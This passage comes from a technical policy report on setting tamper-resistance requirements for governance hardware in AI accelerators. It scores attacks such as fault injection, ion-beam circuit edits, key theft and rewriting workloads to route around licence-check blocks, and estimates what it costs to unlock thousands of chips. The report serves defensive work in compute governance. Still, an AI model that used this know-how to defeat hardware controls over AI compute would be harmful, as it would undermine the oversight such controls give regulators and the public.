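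*Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (Kumar, Mazzoncini and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with scores. The team studied a system that exchanges secret keys encoded in light, and rated two ways of overloading its detector using a table adapted from the Common Criteria. The first attack needs precisely controlled light, an expert and bespoke equipment, and scored 26. The second uses a separate laser and needs only a proficient attacker and specialised equipment, and scored 14. It also needs a less difficult window of opportunity and the same design knowledge, so it takes less effort however the points are assigned. But the second attack did not meet the team's full criteria for success on links shorter than 35 kilometres, so the two attacks may not have the same consequences there.

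Looking for easy paths first also fits the published attacks. Breier and Hou examined ten attacks on car components and found that seven used a debugging, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. They chose the cases themselves, and all the attacks succeeded, so the proportion is not an estimate for attacks in general.

They add a rule that a chip gets no credit for resistance until evidence supports it, and a description of its countermeasures does not count as evidence. Under this rule, Synopsys's claim about its memory would have earned no credit because it was unsupported. But for an attack whose effect is confined to one unit, they accept a summary of a laboratory's evaluation if it covers the right function and nobody has published a similar attack. Before September 2024, Infineon's certificates could have met that condition for its signature function, so the rule could have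 missed the flaw in that function.

Dominance also leaves many pairs of attacks unranked. On the RP2350, the ion-beam attack takes one to two weeks to develop and needs a very expensive machine. If the laser attack took more than a month with a cheap machine, neither would dominate the other, and an evaluator would have to decide how to weigh time against equipment. The points in the JIL table fix that weighting in advance. A certification body would still need them, or some other rule, to set the pass mark.

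## What governance hardware in an AI accelerator must protect

A laboratory cannot score attacks on a governance mechanism until someone has defined what the mechanism protects, because an attack path ends when the attacker reaches something protected. A payment card usually protects a secret key, but an AI accelerator may instead have to protect a function, such as a counter that must stay accurate or a check that must keep blocking unlicensed use. An attacker who only wants a key can destroy the chip while extracting the key, but one who wants to remove a restriction needs the accelerator to work afterwards.

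The definition also has to state whether the asset is unique to one chip or shared. In the earlier example, a shared master key alone lowered the shielded chip's rating from 31 points to 17.

### Counters and firmware on existing chips

The designs that are quickest to implement reuse features that accelerators already have. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 accelerator counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. A licence could set a maximum for these counts. Ansari cites a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. The asset in this design is the chip's ability to count accurately and enforce the limit. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters exist for debugging and firmware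 can access them.

Firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip, therefore needs protection too. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has cryptographically signed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part study, suggest a firmware update that would stop an accelerator unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation.

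That design depends on the signature check inside each chip and on the private key the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. An attacker might get past the check with a well-timed fault, as contestants did on the RP2350, but would have to repeat the fault on every accelerator. The private key never has to be on the chip, but anyone who stole it could sign firmware that every chip with the matching public key would accept. A bug in the firmware could do as much damage, because an owner could exploit it on thousands of chips without opening any of them.

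Existing accelerators also support attestation, which means they can report what they are running. Each H100 uses secret keys installed at the factory to sign reports about its firmware. Someone who extracted one chip's key could forge that chip's reports. This should not compromise other chips as long as each chip has its own key and the verifier notices when one identity appears in several places. Attestation can show which software ran, but Petrie and Aarne point out that it does not prevent the owner from running other software.

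Location checks depend on the same kind of key. A server sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the signing key is near the server. But if the owner has copied the key, a small computer in the approved data centre could answer while the accelerator runs in another country.

### A guarantee processor in a secure enclosure

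*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware called FlexHEG. A "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, and an enclosure would protect both, along with the chip's memory. The guarantee processor would see the data and instructions going in and out, check them against a set of rules, and sign claims about the results. For example, it could confirm that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the model. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every few months.

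This design has both kinds of asset. Each device's signing key is a secret, and anyone who copied it could sign false claims for that device. The rules and the measurements behind them are functions. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may be able to feed false readings to a guarantee processor that is off the main data path. They therefore favour building it into the network card, which handles the traffic between accelerators in different servers.

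Even if every device has its own signing key, breaking into one device could compromise others. In the encryption scheme that Petrie and Aarne outline, each device protects its outgoing data with one key and gives that key to every device it sends data to. An attacker who breaks into one device therefore gets the keys of all the devices that send to it, and can read or forge their messages.

Another weakness affects enclosures that generate a key from the electrical properties of a mesh in their walls. Cutting the mesh destroys the key, so the accelerator can no longer decrypt something it needs, such as its firmware. But an attacker who obtains the decrypted firmware once can unlock all their devices, and Petrie and Aarne note that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

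The enclosure could surround one chip or a whole rack, and opening a rack-sized enclosure would expose dozens of accelerators at once. Technicians would also have to open a larger enclosure more often, because it contains more hardware that can fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians often have to open an enclosure, the owner can disguise tampering as a repair.

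### Thousands of licence checks spread over the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block controls some minor but essential operation, such as routing data left or right, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
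3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its permanent wiring and, if it is valid, increases the allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the block stops the operation it controls.

The random numbers prevent the owner from reusing an old licence. With 10,000 blocks in each of a million chips and two licences a day for each block, the authoriser would issue about 36.5 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new 128-bit number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. This protection fails if an attacker can make the number generator predictable, so the generator's randomness is also an asset.

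The main design stores no secret on the chip, so a laboratory would have to rate attacks on a function that is repeated in thousands of blocks. According to Petrie, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that means more than 50 million successful alterations. This figure holds only if the blocks have no common weakness. An owner who found a way to run useful work that avoided every block would not need to alter any of them.

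The authoriser's private key is a shared secret, and a thief could use it to issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests splitting control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Some of Petrie's alternative blocks do store secrets, in case attackers find a flaw in the main design's cryptography. In one version, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser. For each licence, the block's random number selects 50 of these bits and the authoriser sends them back. After 100 licences, the owner has seen at most half the bits, so they have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next licence. Trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations at one guess a second takes just over a year. That estimate holds only if the owner cannot keep requesting new selections until one consists mostly of bits they have already seen.

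These bits would be in antifuses, the type of memory that Zonenberg and colleagues read with an ion beam. Each block would have its own secret, so reading one secret would not unlock the other blocks.

Petrie allows fewer than 40,000 transistors for each block, so that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small can include fault detectors and protection against side channels. The main design needs less protection against side channels, since checking a signature requires only the public key, but fault detectors would still take up space. Ansari also finds no working prototype of this kind of off-switch.

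The following table summarises the assets in the three designs.

| Design | Asset | Type | Who shares it | How far a break spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing chips | Usage counter and signature check | Function | Each chip has its own | One chip after a physical attack, every chip after a firmware bug |
| Existing chips | Attestation key | Secret | Unique to the chip | That chip's reports |
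| Existing chips | Manufacturer's firmware-signing key | Secret kept off the chip | All chips that trust it | All of those chips |
| Guarantee processor | Signing key | Secret | Unique to the device | That device's claims |
| Guarantee processor | Keys for data traffic | Secret | Devices that communicate | The devices that send data to the opened one |
| Guarantee processor | Rules and measurements | Function | Each device has its own | One enclosure after a physical attack, every device after a logical flaw |
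| Security blocks | Licence check | Function | Each block has its own | One block, unless the blocks have a common flaw |
| Security blocks | Authoriser's private key | Secret kept off the chip | All chips in a batch, or all chips | All of those chips |

### How this differs from a payment card

Unlike a cardholder, the owner of an accelerator may be the attacker, and can wait for better tools or try again after a failed attack. A successful attack stays worthwhile for years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators remains useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears.

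The owner may need to repeat an attack on thousands of accelerators to gain much from it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators over 56 days, so freeing one chip from a licence would not have helped much. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, and a design can meet that goal even if an expert can unlock one chip in a laboratory. A design that keeps a model's weights secret must meet a stricter standard, because the attacker may need to open only one device.

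In some cases the attacker's job is harder because the chip must still work afterwards. A card thief who has extracted the key no longer needs the card, but an owner who wants unrestricted computing needs a chip that still runs at full speed, with its memory, cooling and network connections intact. Cutting out a guarantee processor that carries the chip's network traffic achieves little unless the attacker can replace the connection. The effect of a temporary fault may also not last. In Petrie's design, switching the chip off resets the allowance to zero, so an attacker who had used a fault to make a block grant an allowance would have to repeat the attack.

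A security target for a governance mechanism should therefore define a successful attack. If the definition covers only bypassing the licence check, a laboratory could give a low score to an attack that leaves the accelerator useless.

### When evidence is enough and when the chip must respond

Petrie and Aarne distinguish owners who would cheat only in secret from owners who would break the rules openly. Tamper evidence can deter the first group, because inspectors who find a damaged enclosure can reject the owner's claims about past training. Suitable seals and cameras already exist for monitoring nuclear material. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be much harder. Inspectors also need an accurate inventory, because an owner could report a few opened devices as lost.

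Tamper evidence does not stop an owner who no longer cares what inspectors find. Limits on future use, such as a licence or a cap on the next training run, need a tamper response that disables the accelerator before an attacker can remove the limit. Erasing the signing key is not enough, because an owner who has abandoned the agreement no longer needs the device to sign claims. FlexHEG could instead blow thousands of microscopic fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently.

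Confidential data also needs a tamper response, but the response only has to erase the data and keys before the attacker can read them. Petrie and Aarne add that someone has to find out about the attack, so that nobody trusts that accelerator again. Each accelerator could send a regular "all OK" signal, and the operator would investigate any whose signal stopped.

A tamper response is harder to build than a seal. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the owner unplugs the accelerator, and they may have to react within milliseconds. An enclosure that only regenerates its key from a mesh needs no battery but can take seconds. False alarms are costly if each one destroys an accelerator. Petrie and colleagues also propose keeping the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could use the response to destroy chips remotely.

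Petrie's security blocks avoid part of this problem. They stop by default when licences run out, so they do not have to detect an attack. Petrie still suggests adding an enclosure as an extra layer.

### Ansari's three tiers of attacker

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers according to who they are and what they can realistically do.

| Tier | Attacker | Typical attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Commercial companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Changing poorly protected firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in licence checks |
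| 2 | Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries | Power analysis, electromagnetic measurements and voltage faults on selected chips |
| 3 | States with specialised chip-analysis laboratories | Rewiring with a focused ion beam, probing, full reverse engineering, compromising the supply chain |

Ansari thinks signed firmware and secure boot can in principle deal with the first tier. For the first two tiers, a mechanism should make evasion more expensive than compliance. Against states, Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state could edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and is more concerned about a state inserting a back door during design or manufacturing.

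The tiers are useful for describing motives, but they understate what private attackers can do. Tarnovsky, for example, used an ion beam on Infineon's chips without state backing. Petrie assumes a stronger private attacker than Ansari does, a secret non-state project with a $1 billion budget. Petrie and Aarne also expect that companies under domestic regulation might physically tamper with a small number of devices. A regulator who tested only against firmware attacks because the owners were companies could miss all of these cases.

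The claim that attacks by states do not scale also depends on the asset. It is plausible for a function that the attacker must remove from each chip separately. But if a state extracted a shared key from one chip, it would not have to physically attack the others.

### What current accelerators resist

The makers of current accelerators designed their security features to protect customers' data rather than to support governance. Nvidia's confidential computing is meant to let a cloud customer process confidential data without trusting the other customers or the company that runs the servers. On the H100, it combines secure boot, the factory keys and signed reports with encryption of data travelling between the accelerator and the main processor.

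Physical attack by the owner is largely outside the scope of Nvidia's confidential computing. Its features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", according to a 2024 RAND report that Ansari quotes. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim the technology could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari adds that other makers' confidential-computing systems generally exclude such attacks too. An attacker who opens the server may therefore succeed without defeating any protection the maker promised.

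Such attacks can be cheap. In 2025, academic researchers defeated confidential computing on server processors using hardware that cost between about $50 and $1,000. The attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, tampered with or read the traffic to the processors' memory. Equipment at that price is in the JIL rating's standard class. This also matters for accelerators because the H100's design relies on the server's main processor to verify the accelerator's reports.

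There appears to be no public attack-potential rating for a leading AI accelerator. The nearest certified products are boxed devices that protect cryptographic keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at the highest of the four levels of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. IBM or Private Machines sold all four. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. A FIPS 140 level is not a points score, so it cannot be converted into an AVA_VAN level.

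An accelerator is hard to put in the same kind of box because it produces so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which the enclosure must let out without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the cooling air through metal foam that blocks any direct line of sight, or placing a liquid heat exchanger at the boundary.

### What US bills would require

The Chip Security Act, the US bill most relevant to these designs, is not yet law. It aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures as candidates for the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed such measures on 3 December, according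 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) described Scott's approval as the last one needed to attach the bills to the defence package, and expected the package's text within days.

The committee's version would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips within a year of enactment. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities, so the mechanism need not be a feature of the chip. The strictest option would require the accelerator to signal its location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements potentially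 infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them.

The Chip Security Act addresses tampering mainly through reporting. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. They would require reports to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of actual or attempted tampering. The mechanism would have to be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. None of these provisions sets a tamper-resistance level or specifies a test.

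Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. This matters for any design that relies on tamper evidence, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move any accelerators it has opened elsewhere.

The Commerce Department would have two years to assess enhanced mechanisms and could then take up to two more to require them, so a bill enacted in December 2026 might not produce such a requirement until December 2030. In the meantime, according to Faisal, Nvidia will require its specialised AI cloud customers in other countries to run a program called Fleet Intelligence, which can help US government auditors keep track of the chips. Software is generally easier for an owner to modify than signed firmware.

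The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), already mentioned protection against people who tamper with chips. According to a PolicyRisk summary that seems to describe that version, the assessment would cover tamper resistance and the estimated cost of circumventing the protections at scale. A single JIL total would not provide that cost estimate, because it counts only one repetition of the attack.

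## Setting tamper-resistance requirements for accelerators from the scores

A chip can pass AVA_VAN.5 and still be cheap to unlock by the thousand, so requiring an accelerator's governance mechanism to pass at that level may not be enough. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls a measure tamper-resistant if it makes tampering too expensive for some of the relevant attackers, though others could still afford it. A useful requirement therefore has to specify which attackers' budgets the cost of tampering should exceed, and for how many chips.

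There appears to be no published procedure for deriving a tamper-resistance requirement from attack-potential scores. The procedure in the table below combines existing practice with some inference.

| Step | Published basis | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the asset and say how many chips share it | Common Criteria security targets | The attack succeeds only if the accelerator still works afterwards |
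| List the attack paths to the asset | ENISA's catalogue and Petrie's list of attacks on off-switches | The laboratory should use both lists |
| Set a minimum score for each path | AVA_VAN levels, and payment-terminal rules with a separate minimum for exploitation | Accelerators need an exploitation minimum too, based on the cost of unlocking a fleet |
| Test finished accelerators | Laboratories already score each working path | They should also report the hours, breakage and cost of each repetition |
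| Reassess | EUCC allows for reassessment when threats change | The regulator should fix a schedule and a safety margin in advance |

Smartcard laboratories would need help listing the attack paths. Petrie names eight kinds of attack on embedded off-switches, some of which require no physical tampering. For example, an owner might rewrite a workload so that it uses only parts of the chip that no security block controls. To counter this, Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several security blocks control every path on the chip. Petrie also lists threats outside the chip, such as theft of the authoriser's private key. A chip's score does not cover those, so the regulator needs separate rules for the sites that hold the keys.

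### A separate minimum for exploitation

The owner of a fleet does the identification work once but the exploitation work on every chip, so an attack with a high identification score can still take very little effort to repeat.

Suppose an attack takes more than four months to develop (6 points) and needs several kinds of experts (7), several kinds of bespoke machines (7), and design information that only a few individuals can see (9). Identification then scores 29 points. If the attack produces a script that anyone with an ordinary PC can use to unlock a chip in under an hour, exploitation adds only 2 points, for standard equipment. The total is 31, so the chip passes AVA_VAN.5 on this path even though an owner could use the script to unlock thousands of chips at almost no extra cost.

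A separate minimum for exploitation would close this gap. A reasonable minimum is 14 points, the score for an attack in which each repetition requires between a day and a week (4 points), an expert (4) and a bespoke machine (6). Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip scored an estimated 29 to 34 in total, so the chip might have met the requirement for AVA_VAN.5. It would have failed under this rule, because the attack scored only 13 for exploitation. EUCLEAK was also below the minimum, at 7 to 12. The ion-beam attack on the RP2350 scored exactly 14 for exploitation, but its total of 27 was too low.

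*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls for a guarantee system that is secure against non-invasive attacks, because those scale, but only resistant to invasive ones. Setting a minimum score for exploitation has a similar effect, since attacks that need no ion beam usually earn fewer points for each repetition.

Points alone are still not enough, so the requirement should also set a minimum time or cost per chip. An attack that needs several kinds of experts (6 points) and several bespoke machines (8 points) also scores 14, even if it takes less than an hour per chip. That would be expensive for someone unlocking one accelerator, but an owner with thousands could spread the cost by using the same team and machines for all of them.

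### What payment terminals already require

The card industry already sets separate minimum scores for exploitation for terminals where customers enter their PINs. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) lists them by the attacker's target.

| Target of the attack | Minimum total | Minimum for exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
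| Keys that protect card data | 26 | 13 |
| PINs, by planting a bug in the keypad | 26 | 13 |
| PINs, by measuring sound, power use or emissions | 26 | 13 |
| Data in the chip-card reader of an ordinary terminal | 20 | 10 |
| On-screen prompts, to trick customers into typing a PIN | 18 | 9 |
| Card data from a magnetic stripe or contactless card | 16 | 8 |

These points come from PCI's own table, so 13 PCI points do not correspond to 13 JIL points. A regulator could copy the structure, in which the minimums depend on the asset and at least 43% of the required total has to come from exploitation. A terminal that was very hard to analyse but trivial to modify afterwards would therefore fail.

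Malone (2025), in *Just Published*, has since announced version 7.0 of the PCI rules, with 59 changes to the requirements. Her summary mentions no change to the exploitation minimums, but a regulator should check the current text before copying them.

One change she does mention concerns keys that a terminal does not erase when it detects tampering. The new version takes into account whether extracting such a key would destroy the processor that uses it, and whether the terminal's encryption has forward secrecy, which keeps earlier messages safe if someone later steals a key. Destruction matters even more for a governance mechanism that limits an accelerator's use, because the owner wants the accelerator to keep working.

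### The cost of unlocking a fleet

A simple formula shows why exploitation matters more as the fleet grows. Let *I* be the cost of developing the attack, *N* the number of chips the owner unlocks, and *E* the cost of each repetition. The cost per chip is then:

*I*/*N* + *E*

Suppose an attack costs $5 million to develop. The following table compares repetition costs of $1,000 and $20,000 per chip. All of these figures are illustrative. The 10,000-chip case matches Petrie's goal of preventing unauthorised use on at least that scale.

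| Chips unlocked | Development cost per chip | Cost per chip if *E* = $1,000 | Cost per chip if *E* = $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $50,000 | $51,000 | $70,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $25,000 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $1,500 | $20,500 |
| 100,000 | $50 | $1,050 | $20,050 |

For 100 chips, most of the cost is development. For 10,000 chips, development hardly matters. Doubling it to $10 million would add only $500 per chip. A chip designer would have to raise the development cost by $190 million to add as much per chip as the more expensive repetition does.

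This limits the value of variety in the design. Petrie suggests using several physical layouts and cryptographic algorithms for the security blocks. If four variants quadrupled the development cost to $20 million, the cost per chip would rise by $1,500 in a fleet of 10,000. Variety may still be worthwhile to protect against a single flaw that defeats every block.

#### Breakage

The formula assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a fraction *p* of attempts succeeds and each failure destroys an accelerator worth *V*, the cost per unlocked chip is:

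*I*/*N* + (*E* + (1 − *p*)*V*)/*p*

A fleet owner might unlock 10,000 accelerators that cost $55,000 each, spending $1,000 on each repetition of the attack. If one attempt in ten destroys the accelerator, the cost per unlocked chip rises from $1,500 to about $7,700. The JIL score would not change, because it adds no points for samples when an attack uses fewer than ten. A tamper response that often destroys the accelerator could therefore deter a fleet owner far more than its points suggest.

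#### One point for six days

The JIL time categories are also too coarse for fleets of chips. An attack that takes 23 hours to repeat gets 3 exploitation points for time, and one that takes six days gets 4. If the attack occupies a machine throughout, unlocking 10,000 chips within a year would take 27 machines running around the clock for the 23-hour attack and 165 for the six-day attack. At the $200 an hour that the University of Washington charges for its ion beam, the machine time would cost $46 million for the shorter attack and $288 million for the longer one.

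A single point can therefore represent a difference of $242 million or of only two hours, since an attack that takes 25 hours scores one point more than one that takes 23. The laboratory already has to estimate the time to choose a category, so it could report the hours with little extra work.

### What an unlocked chip is worth

Ansari argues that, for companies and other non-state attackers, evading a mechanism should cost more than complying with it. The cost of evasion should therefore be compared with how much more an unlocked chip is worth to its owner than a compliant one. If the owner can get a licence for a modest fee, the difference is roughly that fee. If nobody will license the owner, it may be close to the accelerator's full value or higher.

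Public estimates of this benefit are hard to find, but prices give a rough guide. A new accelerator costs $55,000, so paying $1,500 to unlock one is about 3% of the price of a new one, and paying $20,500 is about 37%. An owner with no legal way to use the chip might be willing to pay either amount.

In a fleet of 10,000, each repetition of the attack would have to cost $54,500 for unlocking an accelerator to cost as much as buying a new one. The University of Washington charges $365 an hour for the ion beam and an operator, so $54,500 would cover about 149 hours, or nearly four working weeks per chip. With an expert and a bespoke machine, such an attack would score 16 points for exploitation. An attack that took only eight days would score the same, which is another reason to specify the hours. An owner with a large fleet would probably buy machines and train staff, so the hourly cost could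 be lower.

Buyers under export controls may value a working chip at much more than its US price. Ferreira reported that sellers in China were asking up to five or six times the US price for servers with Nvidia's B300. At the same multiple, the premium on a single B300 priced at about $35,000 would be $140,000 to $175,000. These are the highest asking prices and may overstate what most buyers would pay, but a cost of $20,500 would not deter a smuggler who could sell unlocked chips at near that premium.

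Another way to set the requirement is to start from the attacker's budget. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion. Buying 10,000 accelerators at $55,000 each would use $550 million, and developing the attack another $5 million. That leaves $44,500 per chip for exploitation, so a mechanism would have to make each repetition of the attack cost more than $44,500 for the project to be unable to afford 10,000 unlocked chips.

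Inspections can make up part of the difference. If an owner has a 20% chance of losing an unlocked $55,000 accelerator to inspectors, the expected loss is $11,000 per chip. A regulator with a strong inspection programme could therefore accept a lower exploitation cost than one that never inspects the chips after export.

Protection also makes accelerators more expensive. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level support. For an accelerator priced at $55,000, 5% of the price is $2,750. Spending that much could be worthwhile if it raised the cost of each repeat attack from $1,000 to $20,000, but not if it only made the first attack harder.

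### The disputed price of altering a leading-edge chip

Whether a repetition costs closer to $1,000 or $20,000 depends partly on how hard it is to alter the circuits of a leading-edge chip. One informal estimate from an online discussion is less than $1,000 per chip, based on renting a focused ion beam by the hour, about a day of preparation, and less than an hour for one alteration. The main objection is that the features of a 5-nanometre chip are too small and too deeply buried for the method to work. Supporters of the estimate reply that names like "5 nm" are brand names rather than measurements, and that more expensive machines can make finer cuts.

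Petrie gives the objection better support, noting that chips made with processes below 7 nanometres have features too small for most common ion-beam editing tools to resolve. This does not rule out edits with less common tools. Petrie also proposes a mechanism that depends on such edits being difficult, and does not report an attempt to make one on an accelerator.

The work on the RP2350 suggests that the informal estimate is too low. Zonenberg and colleagues expected to spend one to two days on each chip to read its memory, which was made with a much older 40-nanometre process. At the University of Washington's staffed rate, eight to sixteen hours would cost $2,920 to $5,840. The machine may not be in use for all of that time, but altering a working accelerator is harder than reading an old memory. The estimate also leaves out breakage, which would add about $2,900 per unlocked chip if 5%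 of attempts destroyed a $55,000 accelerator.

The number of alterations an attacker must make may matter more than the price of each one. Defeating a mechanism with a single licence check might take only one. Petrie's design has thousands of security blocks, and an attacker would have to disable most of them, which would take more than 5,000 alterations on a chip with 10,000 blocks. At an hour each and $200 an hour, 5,000 alterations would cost $1 million per chip. Even if an automated machine needed only a minute for each, they would take about 83 hours and cost about $16,700. The advantage of having many blocks disappears if they share a weakness that lets the owner bypass them all at once.

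Public measurements of alterations to a leading-edge accelerator are hard to find, so a regulator could commission some before setting a minimum. A laboratory would try to disable a harmless test function on, say, twenty chips made with the relevant process, then report the hours spent, the number of chips destroyed, and whether the rest still ran at full speed. Purpose-made test chips would be cheaper than accelerators for most of this work, but the laboratory would need some finished accelerators to measure the effect of the package.

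### What a public design costs in points

Governments that distrust one another may accept a governance mechanism only if they can inspect its design. Petrie and Aarne therefore want theirs to be open source and auditable, so outsiders can check it for back doors. They would keep the guarantee processor small and separate, so its designers could publish the design without revealing the accelerator maker's trade secrets. Auditors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly selected chips.

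The JIL rating penalises this openness, because public design information earns no points. The penalty is most serious if every chip holds the same secret, since the laboratory then generally awards no exploitation points. The most an attack on a public design with a shared secret can score is:

- 6 points for taking more than four months
- 7 for several kinds of experts
- 0 for design knowledge
- 3 for using more than 100 samples
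- 7 for several kinds of bespoke machines

The total is 23, or 25 if the chip's package is hard to remove. Both are well below the 31 needed for High. ENISA's rule that bespoke equipment should lead to at least a Moderate rating might raise the 23-point result by one level, but not by two. Special test samples cannot raise the limit either, because the laboratory normally uses the lower of two totals, one of which assumes the attacker has no such samples.

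A public design with a shared secret can therefore reach High only if the laboratory judges some factor "not practical", for example because the attack would use up 2,000 chips. If only a few individuals could see the design, the same attack could score 9 more points, for a total of 32. The AVA_VAN.5 rating would then depend on the developer keeping the design secret for as long as the chips were in use.

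Giving each chip its own key removes the problem. The exploitation phase can then add up to 30 points, for a maximum total of 53, even without any points for design knowledge or packaging. The shielded chip from the earlier example, which scores 29 with a public design, could return to 31 if each repetition took more than a week instead of less, or reach 32 with a package of medium difficulty.

Publication can also speed up the attack, because an attacker who has the layout does not need to reconstruct it. Identification might then take less than a month instead of more, which would lower the score by another 2 points. But publication mostly lowers the identification score, and identification contributes little to the cost of unlocking a large fleet. A regulator who cares about thousands of chips could accept a public design and insist on a high exploitation score. Petrie's main design is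 well suited to this, because it stores no secret on the chip and the attacker has to disable the blocks on each chip separately.

### Which existing certification could carry the requirement

A regulator could start from existing Common Criteria protection profiles, each a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product. BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, has certified several that could apply to parts of an accelerator.

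#### A security circuit inside the accelerator

The closest match is BSI-CC-PP-0117, the profile for secure subsystems inside larger chips. The draft European standard prEN 50764, *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), covers products that follow this profile, at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Its scope includes security circuits built into a larger system-on-chip, and its requirements and assessment methods are the same whatever the product's physical form. Under this approach, a security circuit in an accelerator would undergo the same kind of assessment as a separate smartcard chip.

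The draft excludes the applications that run on the certified platform. A governance mechanism's rules would probably run as such an application, so they would need their own evaluation. The connection between the security circuit and the rest of the accelerator also needs testing, because an owner might leave a certified circuit intact but stop its signals from controlling the accelerator. The regulator should therefore require the evaluated product to include the logic that acts on those signals.

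The standard is not final. The national enquiry on the draft closed in April 2026, and publication is scheduled for February 2027.

#### A separate security chip

A maker could instead put a security chip on the accelerator's circuit board. Eurosmart (2026) announced an updated profile for such chips, BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026, which replaces the 2014 version. The new profile has five optional packages, including one for proving the chip's identity to outsiders and one for loading data securely in an uncontrolled environment. Both would be useful for a mechanism that signs reports and receives updates while the owner has the chip. A companion document, BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026, allows some of these functions to be evaluated at a higher level of assurance.

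The security chip might resist every attack and still fail to control the accelerator, because the owner can reach the connection between them. Eurosmart is preparing a third version to cover the Cyber Resilience Act, so a regulator should specify which version applies. Three chipmakers and the security company Thales sponsored the current version. These sponsors know the products well, but they have an interest in requirements that their products can meet.

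#### An enclosure around the accelerator

The method for hardware devices with security boxes is a better fit for a tamper-responsive enclosure. ENISA's document addresses attacks on covers, sensors, protective meshes, the processor that monitors them, and the backup battery, all of which a guarantee processor's enclosure would depend on.

This method also gives less credit for secrecy. Its highest class of design knowledge earns 3 points in identification, compared with 9 in the smartcard table, so a public design would lose fewer points. The laboratory also has to explain why an attacker could not replace critical information with more time and expertise. But the time categories have the same weakness for fleets, because a repetition that takes a day and one that takes a week are again only one point apart.

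An accelerator with a security circuit inside an enclosure might need both methods. The regulator would have to set a minimum for each, because the points come from different tables and cannot be added.

#### FIPS 140-3

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a process similar to FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic modules, could certify the guarantee processor. A FIPS level does not show how much each repetition of an attack would cost, so the regulator would still need a separate estimate. Little is public about the protections in devices certified at the highest level, which Petrie and Aarne attribute to the hardware industry's reliance on secrecy. Governments that want an open design could therefore learn little from those devices.

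The secure-subsystem profile is the best starting point for a mechanism inside the accelerator chip, and the security-box method is the best one for a mechanism that relies on an enclosure. EUCC ratings depend only on the total score, so in either case the regulator would have to add the exploitation minimum as a separate condition.

### Leaving a margin for cheaper attacks

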